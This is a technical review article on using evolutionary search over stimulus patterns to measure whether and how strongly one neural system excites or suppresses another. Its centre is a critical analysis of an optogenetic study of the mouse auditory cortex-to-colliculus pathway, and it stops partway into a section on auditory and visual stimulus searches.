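# Evolutionary search over input patterns as a way to measure the sign and strength of a system's influence

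## What it means to measure influence by searching over inputs

Evolutionary search over input patterns is an experimental method for measuring whether one system excites or suppresses another, and how strongly. The experimenter drives a source system with many patterns and records the response of a downstream system. An algorithm then generates new patterns from those that changed the response most. Neuroscientists use the method on living brains, and researchers use closely related methods on image-recognition networks and language models.

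The more common procedure uses a fixed test pattern, a stimulus or prompt that the experimenter chooses in advance and does not adjust to the response. This takes little effort and is good enough for many questions. But a source can usually take on an enormous number of patterns, and its effect may depend on its pattern of activity as well as on whether it is active. Vila, Williamson and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing optogenetic stimulation protocols in auditory corticofugal neurons*, gave this reason for searching over laser patterns in the mouse auditory cortex instead of using one standard flash.

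### Influence as a function of the pattern

Write x for a pattern, r(x) for the average downstream response when the experimenter drives the source with x, and r₀ for the average response in a control condition, where everything else stays the same but the source receives no drive. The influence of the source under pattern x is then

e(x) = r(x) − r₀

The source raises the downstream response when e(x) is positive and lowers it when e(x) is negative. The size of e(x) is the strength of the influence. e(x) uses averages over repeated trials because a neuron rarely gives the same response twice to the same input.

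The definition depends on the control and on what exactly the experimenter does to the source. Denman and Contreras worked with neurons in layer 6 of the mouse visual cortex that project to the visual thalamus. Driving these neurons reliably reduced the number of spikes that a visual stimulus evoked in the thalamus. If influence were a single number, taking the same projection away should have had the opposite effect everywhere. It raised the spike count in some thalamic neurons and lowered it in others. Driving and silencing are different alterations, and each needs its own e. The same goes for language models, where the alteration may be a new prompt or may be activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with another value and measures the change in output. (A probing classifier, a simple model trained to read a property from a network's activations, involves no alteration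 and so yields no e(x).)

People use "the effect" of a source for three different quantities:

- the effect of one fixed pattern, e(x) at a single x;
- the average effect over some distribution of patterns;
- the range of effects, from the lowest e(x) to the highest, over a search space, which is the set of patterns that the search may propose.

An invented example with one adjustable number, the drive's intensity x, shows how much these can differ. A direct excitatory pathway adds x to the downstream response. An inhibitory pathway has no effect up to an intensity of 10, then subtracts three times the amount above 10, so the net effect is e(x) = x − 3 · max(0, x − 10).

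| Drive x | Excitation | Inhibition | e(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| 10 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| 15 | +15 | −15 | 0 |
| 20 | +20 | −30 | −10 |

An experimenter who tests only at 15 correctly measures zero and may well conclude that the two systems are unconnected, when two strong pathways are canceling each other. Equally accurate tests at 10 and 20 would lead other experimenters to call the connection excitatory and inhibitory, respectively.

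Averaging over many patterns does not settle their dispute. With intensities spread evenly from 0 to 20, the average effect is +2.5, which looks like weak excitation. The average is zero if they are spread from 10 to 20, and −5 if they are spread from 0 to 30. The sign of the average therefore depends partly on the distribution the experimenter picked. A search between 0 and 20, run once for the highest response and once for the lowest, finds +10 and −10. But this range of effects also depends on the search space, and means little unless the search space is reported with it. Between 0 and 10, for example, even a perfect search would find no suppression, because there is none.

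The average effect is sometimes the better measure. If the input distribution matches the source's ordinary activity, the average describes what the source usually does to its target. A search measures only what the source can do, and the pattern that produces the strongest effect may never occur outside the laboratory.

### A cortical pathway that changes sign with frequency

The mouse brain contains a circuit similar to the toy example, but with the two signs in reverse order. Most sensory signals pass through the thalamus on their way to the cortex, and corticothalamic neurons in layer 6 of the cortex send a dense projection back. Shane Crandall, Scott Cruikshank and Barry Connors studied this return pathway in the whisker system in 2015. In a reduced preparation of mouse brain tissue, they used flashes of light to make the corticothalamic neurons fire, a technique called optogenetics.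 According to Brown University (2015), these neurons inhibited their thalamic targets when firing less than once a second and excited them when firing ten times a second.

Alitto and Usrey (2015), in *Dissecting the Dynamics of Corticothalamic Feedback*, explained how one pathway can both excite and suppress a neuron. A cortical axon excites a thalamic relay neuron directly. It also excites neurons in the thalamic reticular nucleus, a thin sheet of inhibitory cells that suppress the same relay neuron. At 0.1 Hz, or one pulse every ten seconds, the relay neuron shows a brief excitation and then a longer suppression. At 10 Hz, the balance shifts toward excitation. The direct excitatory synapses strengthen with repeated use, while inhibition onto the relay neuron falls by about 70 percent. Inhibition falls partly because the reticular neurons fire about 40 percent fewer spikes, and partly because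 their synapses onto the relay neurons weaken with repeated use.

At 0.1 Hz, the sign of e depends on how long the experimenter counts spikes after the pulse. Excitation comes first and suppression follows, so e would be positive over the first moments and negative over a longer window. The experimenter therefore has to fix a time window for the score, the number computed from the downstream response, before assigning a sign to the influence.

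The effect of stimulation depends on frequency in other circuits too, though the frequencies differ. Liu et al., in *Frequency-selective control of cortical and subcortical networks by central thalamus*, stimulated a different part of the thalamus and found that 40 to 100 Hz activated the cortex while 10 Hz reduced its activity. A standard 10 Hz test would therefore show excitation in the whisker pathway and suppression here, and neither result would describe its circuit well. Timing also matters. In the mouse auditory system, *A corticothalamic circuit for dynamic switching between feature detection and discrimination* (2017) describes layer 6 neurons that increase or decrease the gain of thalamus and cortex depending on when they fire relative to the sound.

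Alitto and Usrey suggested that the frequency switch may explain some conflicting results in older studies, especially those in anaesthetised animals, because anaesthesia changes how fast the cortical neurons fire. That is plausible, but the experiment used isolated tissue, and they warned that the switch may not carry over to other thalamic regions.

If frequency were the only variable, the experimenter could sweep it from low to high and plot the curve, with no need for an evolutionary algorithm. Sweeps become impractical when the pattern has several parameters, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Five parameters with ten settings each make 100,000 patterns. Testing each once, at two seconds per trial, would take more than 55 hours, which is far longer than experimenters can usually record from one neuron.

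### The search loop

A genetic algorithm tries a small fraction of those patterns, using the scores so far to select which to try next. Vila and colleagues used a simple version that illustrates the general method and the scale of such a search.

1. The experimenter fixes the search space (which parameters may vary, between what limits and in what steps) and the score. Both stay fixed for the whole run.
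2. The algorithm draws a first generation at random. Theirs had 48 random patterns, plus two control trials in which the source received no drive.
3. The experimenter presents each pattern and records its score, here the average of two presentations.
4. The algorithm ranks the patterns and keeps the ten best as breeders.
5. Each breeder produces offspring by mutation: one or more of its parameters move to a neighbouring value, so that a laser power of 15 milliwatts might become 10 or 20. Many genetic algorithms also cross two parents, taking some parameters from each.
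6. The next generation of 50 mixes 37 offspring with 10 fresh random patterns, two controls and one "yardstick", the best pattern of the first generation, which returns unchanged in every later one.
7. Scoring, selection and mutation repeat until the run reaches a set number of generations (five, in this case) or exhausts its budget of trials.

Fresh random patterns can reach regions that a search moving in small steps would miss, though most of them will score worse than the offspring. In the toy example, suppose a search for the lowest response starts at x = 8 and moves only to neighbouring values. Going up to 9 raises the response, so the search goes down to x = 0, where e = 0, and stays there. It never crosses the hump at 10 to reach the suppression on the other side. Ten added random patterns, drawn evenly from 0 to 20, would each have a one in four chance of landing above 15, where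 e is negative, and the chance that at least one does is about 94 percent. Mutation can then carry the search the rest of the way to 20.

Over a long recording, a neuron may become less responsive or the electrode may shift, and the scores of all patterns will drift together. If the breeders' scores rise while the controls' scores stay level, drift does not explain the improvement. The yardstick also helps detect drift, using a pattern that does drive the source. Because it was chosen for having the highest score in a noisy first generation, its score will tend to drop in the second even if nothing about the neuron has changed. Only its scores from the second generation onward are therefore of much use for detecting drift.

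One run of this loop cannot establish the sign. A run that selects for high scores ends at the highest response it can find, which in a purely suppressive connection may come from the pattern that suppresses least. The experimenter therefore runs the search twice, breeding from the highest scores in one run and the lowest in the other, and compares both end points with the control. If the raising run ends above the control and the lowering run ends below it, the source can push the response either way, and the sign depends on the pattern. If the raising run ends above the control but the lowering run does not end below it, the search has found only excitation. The reverse result suggests suppression. If neither run moves away from the control, either the influence is weak throughout the search space or the search has missed the patterns that have a strong effect.

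### Black-box and gradient-based search

The loop is a black-box search because it uses only inputs and measured scores, without any knowledge of what lies between the source and the response. Gradient-based search also needs the derivative of the score with respect to every element of the pattern. An experimenter who has an artificial network's weights can calculate these derivatives exactly and learn in one step which way to change every element. This calculation is not possible in a brain, or in a language model that the experimenter can reach only by sending it prompts.

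The boundary between slope-climbing and black-box methods is slightly blurred in practice. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, divided the methods for raising a neuron's firing rate into those that climb the local slope of the response and those that use genetic or evolutionary algorithms. But several of the slope-climbing methods estimate the slope from the responses themselves. One of them, ALOPEX, makes small random changes to the stimulus, correlates them with the changes in firing rate, and moves the stimulus accordingly. An early experiment applied it to neurons in the frog's visual system. ALOPEX needs only inputs and scores, so it belongs with the black-box methods. It differs from a genetic algorithm in that it moves a single point through the search space and can get stuck on a minor peak. A genetic algorithm is less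 likely to get stuck because it searches from many points at once.

In a hybrid approach, the experimenter fits a model to recorded responses and then searches for input patterns on the model, often using its gradients. This saves a great deal of recording time, but the resulting pattern is only known to produce an extreme response in the model until somebody presents it to the real system.

Black-box search is general, but it needs many trials. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, report that one experiment on a visual neuron usually allows 1,000 to 3,000 image presentations, or 20 to 40 minutes. Their search space had 4,096 dimensions, more than the number of trials. They compared methods on artificial neurons with 3,000 trials each, scoring every method against the highest activation that any of them had reached. Random sampling,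 the baseline that any search has to beat, reached 0.14 of that level. The best method, CMA-ES (an evolution strategy that adapts the distribution from which it draws its candidates), reached 0.70, so using past scores to choose new patterns clearly helps.

### Selection bias and the fresh retest

Every method that keeps the best of many noisy scores overestimates how good the best ones are. Suppose that none of the 48 patterns in a first generation has any effect, so e(x) = 0 for each, and that each score carries independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. If the experimenter keeps the ten patterns with the highest scores, those scores will average about 1.35 s above their true value of zero. The top 10/48 of a normal distribution has a mean of about 1.38 standard deviations, and a small correction for having only 48 draws lowers that to 1.35. The highest single score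 will be about 2.2 s.

A lowering run has the opposite bias, with the bottom ten at about −1.35 s. This is a particular problem for a method meant to find the sign of an influence, because an experimenter who takes both sets of scores at face value will report, from noise alone, that the source excites under some patterns and suppresses under others.

Presenting each pattern more times reduces the overestimate but doesn't eliminate it. If a single trial has standard deviation σ, the average of two trials has standard deviation s = 0.71σ, and the ten highest-scoring of 48 useless patterns still look about 0.95σ better than they are. Real differences between patterns reduce the overestimate further, since the top scores then depend partly on real effects, but some of it remains.

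A run's trend across generations is more trustworthy than its level in any one generation. If no pattern has any effect, the top ten will still be above the control, but by roughly the same amount in every generation. Noise is less likely to produce steady improvement. Vila and colleagues used the slope across generations to decide whether a search had worked, and tested a neuron further only if the slope was in the intended direction. The slope does not measure how large the final pattern's effect is.

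To estimate the chosen pattern's effect without bias, the experimenter has to retest it. After the search ends, the experimenter presents the pattern unchanged on fresh trials, together with the control, and leaves the search scores out of the estimate. The noise in the new trials did not affect which pattern was chosen, so it does not bias their average. Vila and colleagues averaged 50 to 100 trials per condition at this stage. With 50 trials each for the pattern and the control, the standard error of e(x) is 0.2σ if the trials are independent and equally noisy in both conditions. The control should get as many trials as the pattern, because an error in r₀ shifts every e(x) by the same amount and can flip the estimated sign of a small effect. Retesting several finalists and reporting only the best one reintroduces some of the bias.

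Retesting the most excitatory pattern found by a search measures that pattern's influence and gives a lower bound on the maximum over the search space. If the retest gives +8, that pattern achieves about +8, within the error of the retest, so the true maximum is at least about that high and may be much higher. DiMattina and Zhang pointed out that, without prior knowledge of the neuron, one cannot prove that a stimulus found by trial and error is the best one. The same holds for suppression, where the retested value is a lower bound on how strongly the source can suppress.

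Noise loosens the bound because it causes errors in the selection step as well as in the final estimate. In the deepest layer that Wang and Ponce tested, CMA-ES found images that reached 0.73 of the best known activation when responses were noiseless, but only 0.32 when the noise was half the size of the response. Both figures are noise-free activations of the images found, so the gap arises because the search found worse images, and retesting them would not close it.

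Failing to find an effect is much weaker evidence than finding one. If one in a thousand patterns in the search space is suppressive, a first generation of 48 random patterns has a less than 5 percent chance of including one. Unless scores happen to improve as patterns become more like the suppressive ones, a run that searches for them will probably finish without finding any.

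## Laser patterns in the mouse auditory cortex

Vila and colleagues ran this search on a pathway that descends from the auditory cortex to the inferior colliculus, the main hearing centre of the midbrain. A standard laser pulse to the cortex had little effect on the midbrain neurons. The search found patterns that raised their firing and, in other runs, patterns that lowered it. The evidence for the increases is good, but the evidence for the decreases is weaker than the headline figures suggest, and the best of it comes from seven neurons.

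### The pathway and the preparation

Nearly all information from the ears passes through the inferior colliculus on its way to the cortex, and the cortex sends axons back to it. These axons start in layers 5 and 6 of the cortex (Vaithiyalingam Chandra Sekaran, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021, *Patterns of Unilateral and Bilateral Projections From Layers 5 and 6*). The pathway plays a part in processing complex sounds, in learning and in defensive behaviour (Schmitt, Andrea and colleagues, 2023, *Distinct topographic organization and network activity patterns of corticocollicular neurons*). Its axons release glutamate, an excitatory transmitter, so one would expect cortical activity to excite the colliculus. Most of the axons end in the colliculus's outer shell, and a few branches reach its central nucleus.

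Earlier experimenters had stimulated the auditory cortex with electrodes or silenced it by cooling, often in anaesthetised animals. Both methods affect many kinds of cell at once, and electrical stimulation also excites axons that pass through the area. Vila and colleagues instead used a virus to give cortical neurons Chronos, a channel that makes a neuron fire when light hits it. They chose Chronos for its sensitivity, which widens the range of laser settings that work. Its speed matters just as much here, because neurons that can't keep up with a train of pulses will fire the same way in response to many different laser patterns. Conventional light-sensitive channels are slow, a drawback that Guo, Hight and colleagues (2015) raised in their work on the auditory system, *Hearing the light*. Neurons with Chronos can follow 100 pulses per second, twice the fastest rate in this search.

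In five of the ten mice, the optic fibre sat on the surface of the auditory cortex. In the other five, it sat deep in the brain, next to the bundle of descending axons where the bundle enters the midbrain. The mice were awake, with their heads held still, and could walk on a disk while a 32-channel electrode array recorded from the colliculus.

Every trial of the search included the same sound, a 250 ms burst of white noise at 40 decibels. The control response r₀ is the response to the noise without the laser, and e(x) is the change that laser pattern x makes to that response. Holding the sound constant kept the search short enough to finish before the neuron was lost, but the results apply only to that sound at that loudness.

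### What a single pulse found

The fixed test pattern was an unbroken 250 ms pulse at 10 mW, delivered together with the noise. It significantly raised firing in fewer than 15 percent of the recorded units and lowered it in fewer than 8 percent. A unit is a neuron distinguished from its neighbours by the shape of its spikes. At a significance threshold of 0.05, chance alone would put about 2.5 percent of units in each group.

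Vila and colleagues also sorted the 178 units into three groups: units outside the central nucleus, units inside it that responded to a narrow range of pitches, and units inside it that responded to a broad range. Firing changed reliably only in the broadly tuned group, where it rose by 6 percent. From these results alone, an experimenter would report a weak connection that mostly excites.

In their 2018 preprint, Vila and colleagues asked whether other kinds of stimulation could "more faithfully reveal" the strength of the connection. In the published paper, they asked whether they could adjust its strength. The second wording describes a search better, because neither the fixed pulse nor the search measures one true strength.

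### The search space

The laser patterns were trains of pulses with five adjustable parameters.

| Parameter | Lowest | Highest | Step | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse rate | 5 Hz | 50 Hz | 5 Hz | 10 |
| Pulse width | 5 ms | 19 ms | 2 ms | 8 |
| Laser onset relative to noise onset | −200 ms | +200 ms | 50 ms | 9 |
| Power | 0 mW | 30 mW | 5 mW | 7 |
| Duration of the train | 50 ms | 450 ms | 100 ms | 5 |

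These settings make 25,200 combinations but somewhat fewer distinct stimuli. A 50 ms train contains a single pulse at 5, 10 or 15 Hz. More importantly, at 0 mW the laser is off and the other four parameters make no difference, so 3,600 of the combinations are the same as the control. In the lowering runs, an algorithm searching for the lowest response can therefore always select no stimulation.

The fixed pulse was not in the search space, since no train had pulses longer than 19 ms. The nearest combination is a 250 ms train of 19 ms pulses at 50 Hz and 10 mW, which keeps the laser on 95 percent of the time. But the search also included powers up to 30 mW and durations up to 450 ms, and its brightest, longest train delivers about five times as much light as the fixed pulse. If an evolved pattern does better than the fixed pulse, the reason may be its timing or the extra light.

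With two presentations of each pattern and two seconds per trial, the five generations of 50 took about 17 minutes. The search could test at most 236 laser patterns (48 in the first generation and 47 new ones in each of the next four), or less than 1 percent of the possible combinations. Testing every combination once would have taken 14 hours.

The score was the firing rate of one neuron, the driver unit, during the 250 ms of noise. Vila and colleagues discarded a pattern if the rate differed between its two presentations by more than 25 spikes per second (about six spikes in 250 ms) or if the rate exceeded 400 spikes per second. These rules removed 2.2 percent of the patterns, probably including some that scored high by chance and would otherwise have been selected for breeding.

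### Breeding for more and for less

In 21 runs the algorithm bred from the highest-scoring patterns, and the median normalised firing rate rose from 0.54 with sound alone to 0.89 with the evolved patterns. In 20 other runs it bred from the lowest-scoring patterns, and the median fell from 0.69 to 0.45. Random patterns across all 41 runs raised the median only from 0.56 to 0.63, so the average effect over this search space is weak excitation, much like that of the fixed pulse.

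In tests on individual units, the evolved patterns significantly raised firing in 19 of the 21 runs meant to raise it and significantly lowered it in 17 of the 20 runs meant to lower it. Random patterns had a significant effect in 3 of the 41 runs (7 percent, though the paper reports 5 percent). These are the paper's most striking figures and the most exposed to selection bias.

The evolved figures come from the five best patterns of each run, chosen and measured with the same scores. If no pattern had any effect, the five highest of the 47 new patterns in a generation would average about 1.7 s above their true value, where s is the standard deviation of the noise in each score. Even the fifth highest would be about 1.3 s above it, a level that only about one in ten control scores would reach. If the five come from the whole run of 236 patterns, the average rises to about 2.4 s. A significance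 test that treats such scores as ordinary measurements will often show an effect where none exists. The random comparison did not have this advantage, because it averaged good random patterns with bad ones. Comparing the five best evolved patterns with the five best random ones would have been fairer.

Two other results are more convincing.

| Evidence | Raising runs | Lowering runs | Effect of selection bias |
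|---|---|---|---|
| Five best patterns against sound alone | 19 of 21 units | 17 of 20 units | Large |
| Slope of breeders' scores across generations | Up, p = 0.00009 (21 units) | Down, p = 0.03 (20 units) | Small, since it is similar in every generation |
| Retest on fresh trials | Up, p = 0.001 (11 units) | Down, p = 0.03 (7 units) | None from the search scores |

The slopes show that the algorithm was learning. Breeders' scores rose or fell in the intended direction, while scores for the controls and random patterns stayed level (p = 0.4 and 0.76).

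But a falling slope does not establish suppression. Random patterns tend to excite, so a lowering run usually starts from patterns that raise firing a little. The run can then bring the scores down to the control level just by reducing the laser power towards zero, without finding a suppressive pattern. The slope in the raising runs doesn't have this problem, because turning the laser off would not have raised the response above the control.

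The case for suppression therefore depends on the retests. Vila and colleagues compared the chosen pattern, the fixed pulse and the sound alone on fresh trials. They summarised the change in each unit with an index:

(r(x) − r₀) / (r(x) + r₀)

The numerator is e(x), so the index has the same sign as the influence. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures proportional change. A rise from 20 to 30 spikes per second gives +0.2, and so does a rise from 2 to 3.

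The index was reliably positive in the 11 driver units from raising runs and reliably negative in the 7 from lowering runs. If the paper used the exact two-sided form of its signed-rank test, p = 0.001 for the raising runs means that all 11 units went up, and p = 0.03 for the lowering runs fits six units going down and the seventh hardly changing. That is decent evidence that suppression exists, though it comes from only seven units. The experimenters retested a neuron only if its slope had gone in the intended direction and they could still record from it, so the retests can't show how common such neurons are.

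The paper also treats the raising and lowering runs as separate samples and does not compare their end points in the same neuron. It shows that stimulating the cortex can raise activity in some collicular neurons and lower it in others. The stronger claim, that changing only the laser pattern can reverse the sign of the effect on a single neuron, would require both runs and both retests on that neuron.

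### The neurons that did not steer the search

The electrode array picked up many other neurons during each run. Vila and colleagues called them passenger units because the driver unit guided the search. Passenger units are useful because the algorithm did not choose the pattern to suit them, and because they show how far an effect spreads.

Patterns that raised the driver's firing also raised the firing of passengers (168 units, p = 0.0001). Patterns that lowered the driver's firing caused no significant change in the passengers (149 units, p = 0.06), and some passengers may have fired more. So a laser pattern can suppress one neuron without suppressing its neighbours, and the sign of an influence depends on the source, the pattern and the target. If the search had scored patterns by the average firing of all the recorded neurons, the runs meant to lower firing might have found little or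 no effect.

The raising patterns also did better than the fixed pulse, more than doubling the share of units with significantly increased firing. The improvement was significant among broadly tuned central units (p = 0.02) and among units outside the central nucleus (p = 0.003). Narrowly tuned central units barely responded to either. The three groups total 179 units, which equals the 168 passengers plus the 11 drivers, so this comparison probably includes a few neurons for which the search had picked the pattern, though 11 units out of 179 are unlikely to change the result much.

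The p-values for passengers are harder to trust. Neurons recorded together share a mouse, a laser pattern and the mouse's level of alertness, so the 168 neurons are not 168 independent tests. Analyzing the data by run or by mouse would have been more cautious and would probably have given larger p-values.

Vila and colleagues also presented the evolved patterns without any sound, and the index moved further from zero than it did with the noise. This could happen even if the cortex has no more influence over the colliculus in silence. The noise adds firing to both conditions, which enlarges the denominator of the index and brings the index closer to zero even if e(x) stays the same.

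### Did the search find the best pattern?

The search tested so few patterns that it could easily have settled on a local maximum. To check, the experimenters took the best pattern found for some of the neurons and varied each of its five parameters in turn across the full range, holding the other four fixed. They presented each setting 10 to 20 times. As a parameter increased, firing kept rising in some neurons, levelled off in others, and peaked at an intermediate value in the rest.

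For each curve, they calculated the gap between the highest firing rate and the rate at the setting the search had chosen, then compared it with the gap for settings drawn at random from the same curve. The search came closer to the highest rate than chance on all five parameters, in samples of 23 to 31 neurons. The evidence was strongest for onset and duration (p < 0.00001 for both) and weakest for pulse width (p = 0.02).

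This is good evidence that the algorithm found an effective pattern, but not that it found the best one. Besides the chosen pattern, the five curves cover only 34 others, each differing from it in a single parameter. They would miss a better pattern that needs two changes at once. For example, longer pulses might help only at a lower pulse rate, since 19 ms pulses at 50 Hz leave gaps of just 1 ms.

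Vila and colleagues also used these curves to measure which parameters mattered most. They defined a parameter's leverage as the distance from the peak of its curve to the curve's mean, in standard deviations. Pulse rate and laser onset had the highest leverage, which they took as a hint about which features of spike timing the cortex might use during active listening.

The ranking is somewhat suspect because the measure favours parameters with more settings. With n settings, the peak can't lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations above the mean, which is about 2.8 for ten settings and 1.8 for five. Noise alone would give an average leverage of about 1.6 with ten settings and 1.2 with five. Pulse rate had ten settings and onset had nine, more than any other parameter, so they would on average have come first even if no parameter had any effect.

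Onset also affects the score because only spikes during the noise count. A train that starts 200 ms after the noise begins overlaps with it for just 50 ms, and a 50 ms train that starts 200 ms before the noise ends 150 ms before counting begins. Changing the onset therefore changes how much of the laser's effect is counted, whether or not the colliculus is sensitive to the timing.

### How an excitatory pathway can suppress

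Glutamate from the cortex excites the neurons it reaches, so suppression needs at least one more step. Vila and colleagues proposed that some laser patterns activate inhibitory neurons in the colliculus, which then suppress their neighbours. Inhibitory neurons make up about 20 to 25 percent of the neurons in the colliculus, according to *Ultrastructural characterization of neuropeptide Y synapses in the central inferior colliculus*. *Lineage-tracing reveals an expanded population of NPY neurons in the inferior colliculus* showed that one large class of them sends inhibitory connections to nearby neurons.

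The awkward part is that cortical axons mostly contact excitatory neurons in the colliculus. Oberle, Ford and colleagues (2023), in *Recurrent Circuits Amplify Corticofugal Signals and Drive Feedforward Inhibition*, found a longer route, which Oberle and Apostolides, in *insights into sound processing in the brain*, describe for a general audience. They recorded from inhibitory and excitatory neurons in slices of the colliculus while using light to activate the cortical axons. The signal travels in four steps:

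1. Cortical axons excite excitatory neurons in the colliculus.
2. Some of those neurons fire.
3. Their spikes excite inhibitory neurons nearby, which fire in turn.
4. The inhibitory neurons suppress other neurons in the local circuit.

This fits the finding that suppression of a driver unit did not spread to the passengers. It also suggests how the laser pattern could affect the sign of the influence. The second step requires spikes, and single cortical axons have weak effects. In *Synaptic mechanisms of top-down control in the non-lemniscal inferior colliculus*, Oberle, Ford and colleagues (2022) measured an average response of only 0.84 millivolts when they activated one axon or very few. Weak stimulation might therefore produce only direct excitation, while stimulation that makes enough axons fire together might also produce inhibition.

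An experiment with electrodes offers some support. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Cortical Stimulation Induces Excitatory Postsynaptic Potentials of Inferior Colliculus Neurons*, stimulated the auditory cortex of anaesthetised mice and recorded from inside neurons of the central nucleus. Of the 42 neurons that responded, 36 showed excitation, with an average threshold of 38 microamperes. The other six showed inhibition, and only at 96 microamperes or more. But Qi and colleagues did not find any neurons that switched from excitation to inhibition as the current rose.

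The laser patterns are evidence against the idea that strong stimulation brought in the inhibition. If it had, the patterns that lowered firing should have been the stronger ones, but on average they had lower pulse rates, shorter trains and less power than the patterns that raised it. One possible explanation is that some of the runs meant to lower firing found no real suppression and drifted towards zero power, which would pull down the average.

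Timing is another possible explanation. Oberle and colleagues stimulated the cortex in the living brain with four-second trains at 20 Hz. The collicular neurons stayed slightly excited during the train, but in 14 of 19 the voltage then dropped below its resting level and took several seconds to recover. During this dip, a sound would be less likely to excite the neuron. The search space contains short trains that end before the noise starts, and raising patterns tended to have a more positive onset, which presumably means the laser started later. So suppression might partly be an after-effect of excitation. This is a guess, since the trains in the search were at most 450 ms long and may leave a much smaller dip.

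The preference for fast pulses in the raising runs is easier to explain. In the living brain, the excitation from one flash stayed above half its peak for about 18 ms. Pulses at 5 Hz are 200 ms apart, so each response fades before the next begins, but at 50 Hz the responses overlap and add up. The synapses weaken with repeated pulses, and in slices the tenth response in a 50 Hz train was only 39 percent as large as the first, compared with 83 percent at 20 Hz. Even so, the combined voltage at the tenth pulse reached 78 percent of what it would have been without weakening.

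Suppression could also arise without the colliculus's own inhibitory cells. Bertero, Garcia and Apicella (2021), in *Corticofugal VIP Gabaergic Projection Neurons in the Mouse Auditory and Motor Cortex*, traced axons from a class of inhibitory neurons in the auditory cortex to the inferior colliculus. Vila and colleagues delivered Chronos with a genetic switch that works in neurons generally, so the laser could have driven these inhibitory axons along with the glutamatergic ones. Bertero and colleagues did not measure how the axons affect collicular neurons. The explanation based on local inhibitory cells has physiological evidence behind it and seems more likely, but the laser experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

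### What the laser did to the cortex

Vila and colleagues controlled the laser and measured the colliculus, but they did not record from the cortical neurons they were stimulating, so they had to infer what those neurons did. When two laser patterns had different effects, the patterns may have produced different rhythms of cortical firing, or one may have made more cortical neurons fire.

They thought this unlikely, mainly because the effects differed so much between the three groups of collicular units. They argued that if some patterns just drove the cortex better, all three groups should have changed alike. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the groups receive different amounts of input from the cortex and combine it with other inputs in different ways. More cortical spikes could easily have a large effect on one group and almost none on another.

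A difference in sign doesn't prove that timing matters either, because the amount of drive alone can turn excitation into suppression, as in the toy example with one adjustable intensity. The experiment establishes that the sign and strength of the effect depend on the laser pattern. The paper's conclusion that they depend on how cortical neurons are "activated in time" is plausible, and more so given the whisker pathway that Crandall studied, but confirming it would require direct recordings from the cortex.

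Interactions between cortical neurons might also contribute to the difference between the fixed pulse and the evolved patterns. Light on the surface of the cortex drives every neuron there that carries Chronos, and those neurons then excite or inhibit one another. Light on the axon bundle should bypass much of that, although spikes can also travel backwards along an axon to the cortex. The difference was similar with both fibre placements (p > 0.63), so interactions within the cortex are probably not the main cause. With five mice in each group, a moderate effect of placement could have gone unnoticed.

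The route from the cortex to the colliculus may also be indirect. Many of the same cortical neurons send branches to the thalamus and the striatum, and the score includes any effect that reaches the driver unit through those regions. This is a problem only if someone reads e(x) as the strength of one set of synapses rather than as a measure of total influence.

### Later tests of the same pathway

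Other groups have since driven, silenced and removed the auditory cortex's input to the colliculus, though none of the studies below repeated the evolutionary search. In *Auditory cortex shapes sound responses in the inferior colliculus*, Blackwell, Lesicko and colleagues (2020) used a more selective method, putting the light-sensitive channel only in cortical neurons that project to the colliculus. With no sound, a fixed 250 ms pulse of light raised average firing from 4.8 to 5.6 spikes per second, an effect they found surprisingly small. With clicks, the pulse lowered the response from 10.7 to 10.4. Both results agree with the weak effects of the fixed pulse in the earlier experiment.

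Blackwell and colleagues' tests with tones show how much the sign can depend on the score. They defined the response to a tone as firing during the tone minus background firing. When the light came on 20 ms before the tone, background firing rose from 3.7 to 5.6 spikes per second, while the response fell from 13.9 to 11.8. These changes nearly cancel, so total firing during the tone hardly changed. Vila and colleagues scored total firing. A search that used their score would find almost no effect in these data, while one that subtracted the background would find suppression.

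Blackwell and colleagues also silenced the pathway, and collicular firing stayed at 9.5 spikes per second. They concluded that the cortex affects the colliculus when the cortex is driven but contributes little at rest. In *Midbrain encodes sound detection behavior without auditory cortex*, Lee, Weissenberger and colleagues (2024) removed the auditory cortex on both sides in some of their mice. These mice learned to detect clicks as quickly as the others. Lee and colleagues sorted the responses of 2,649 collicular neurons into ten types, and all ten appeared with and without the cortex, in broadly similar proportions. Firing predicted the animals' behaviour somewhat better when the cortex was intact. A brain has time to adapt after a lesion, so this result may understate what the cortex normally does.

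This is consistent with the search, which measured what the pathway can do under a laser, but it suggests that the large effects at the ends of the range are poor guides to what the cortex ordinarily contributes. The pulse rates were realistic enough, since the cortical neurons in this pathway fire at roughly 10 to 50 spikes per second in response to sound. But a laser pulse makes many of them fire almost simultaneously, and Vila and colleagues left open whether the cortex ever produces such patterns by itself.

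## Images evolved for single neurons in monkey visual cortex

Most experimenters who evolve patterns for neurons vary what the animal sees or hears. Vila and colleagues instead evolved patterns of light that directly stimulated one part of the brain.

Here the pattern x is a picture or a sound, and e(x) is the influence of that stimulus on the driver unit through every route from the eye or ear. Measuring e(x) shows which stimuli the neuron responds to most strongly, but not whether one brain area excites or suppresses another, because an image can raise a neuron's firing either by activating cells that excite it or by suppressing cells that inhibit it.

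### Searches over sounds and solid shapes

Auditory researchers had an early reason to automate the search for effective stimuli. Lines of the right orientation strongly activate many neurons in the early visual cortex, but the auditory cortex has no obvious equivalent. *In search of the best stimulus* reports that units in the cat's auditory cortex respond to tones, clicks, noise and natural sounds, and that no single family of sounds is best for all of them. It introduces an automatic procedure for searching high-dimensional sound spaces. In 2003, Bleeck, Patterson and Winter used a genetic algorithm to evolve effective sounds for auditory neurons.

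Sounds differ in frequency, temporal modulation, intensity and location, and a neuron late in the auditory pathway may respond only when several of these have the right values at once. An experimenter who sweeps one property will miss the response if the others are wrong. Chambers and colleagues (2014) adjusted several properties at once in response to the neuron's spikes and quickly found such combinations (*Online stimulus optimization rapidly reveals multidimensional selectivity in auditory cortical neurons*). Sloas, Zhuo and colleagues (2016) used evolutionary search to study how the properties interact (*Interactions across Multiple Stimulus Dimensions in Primary Auditory Cortex*).

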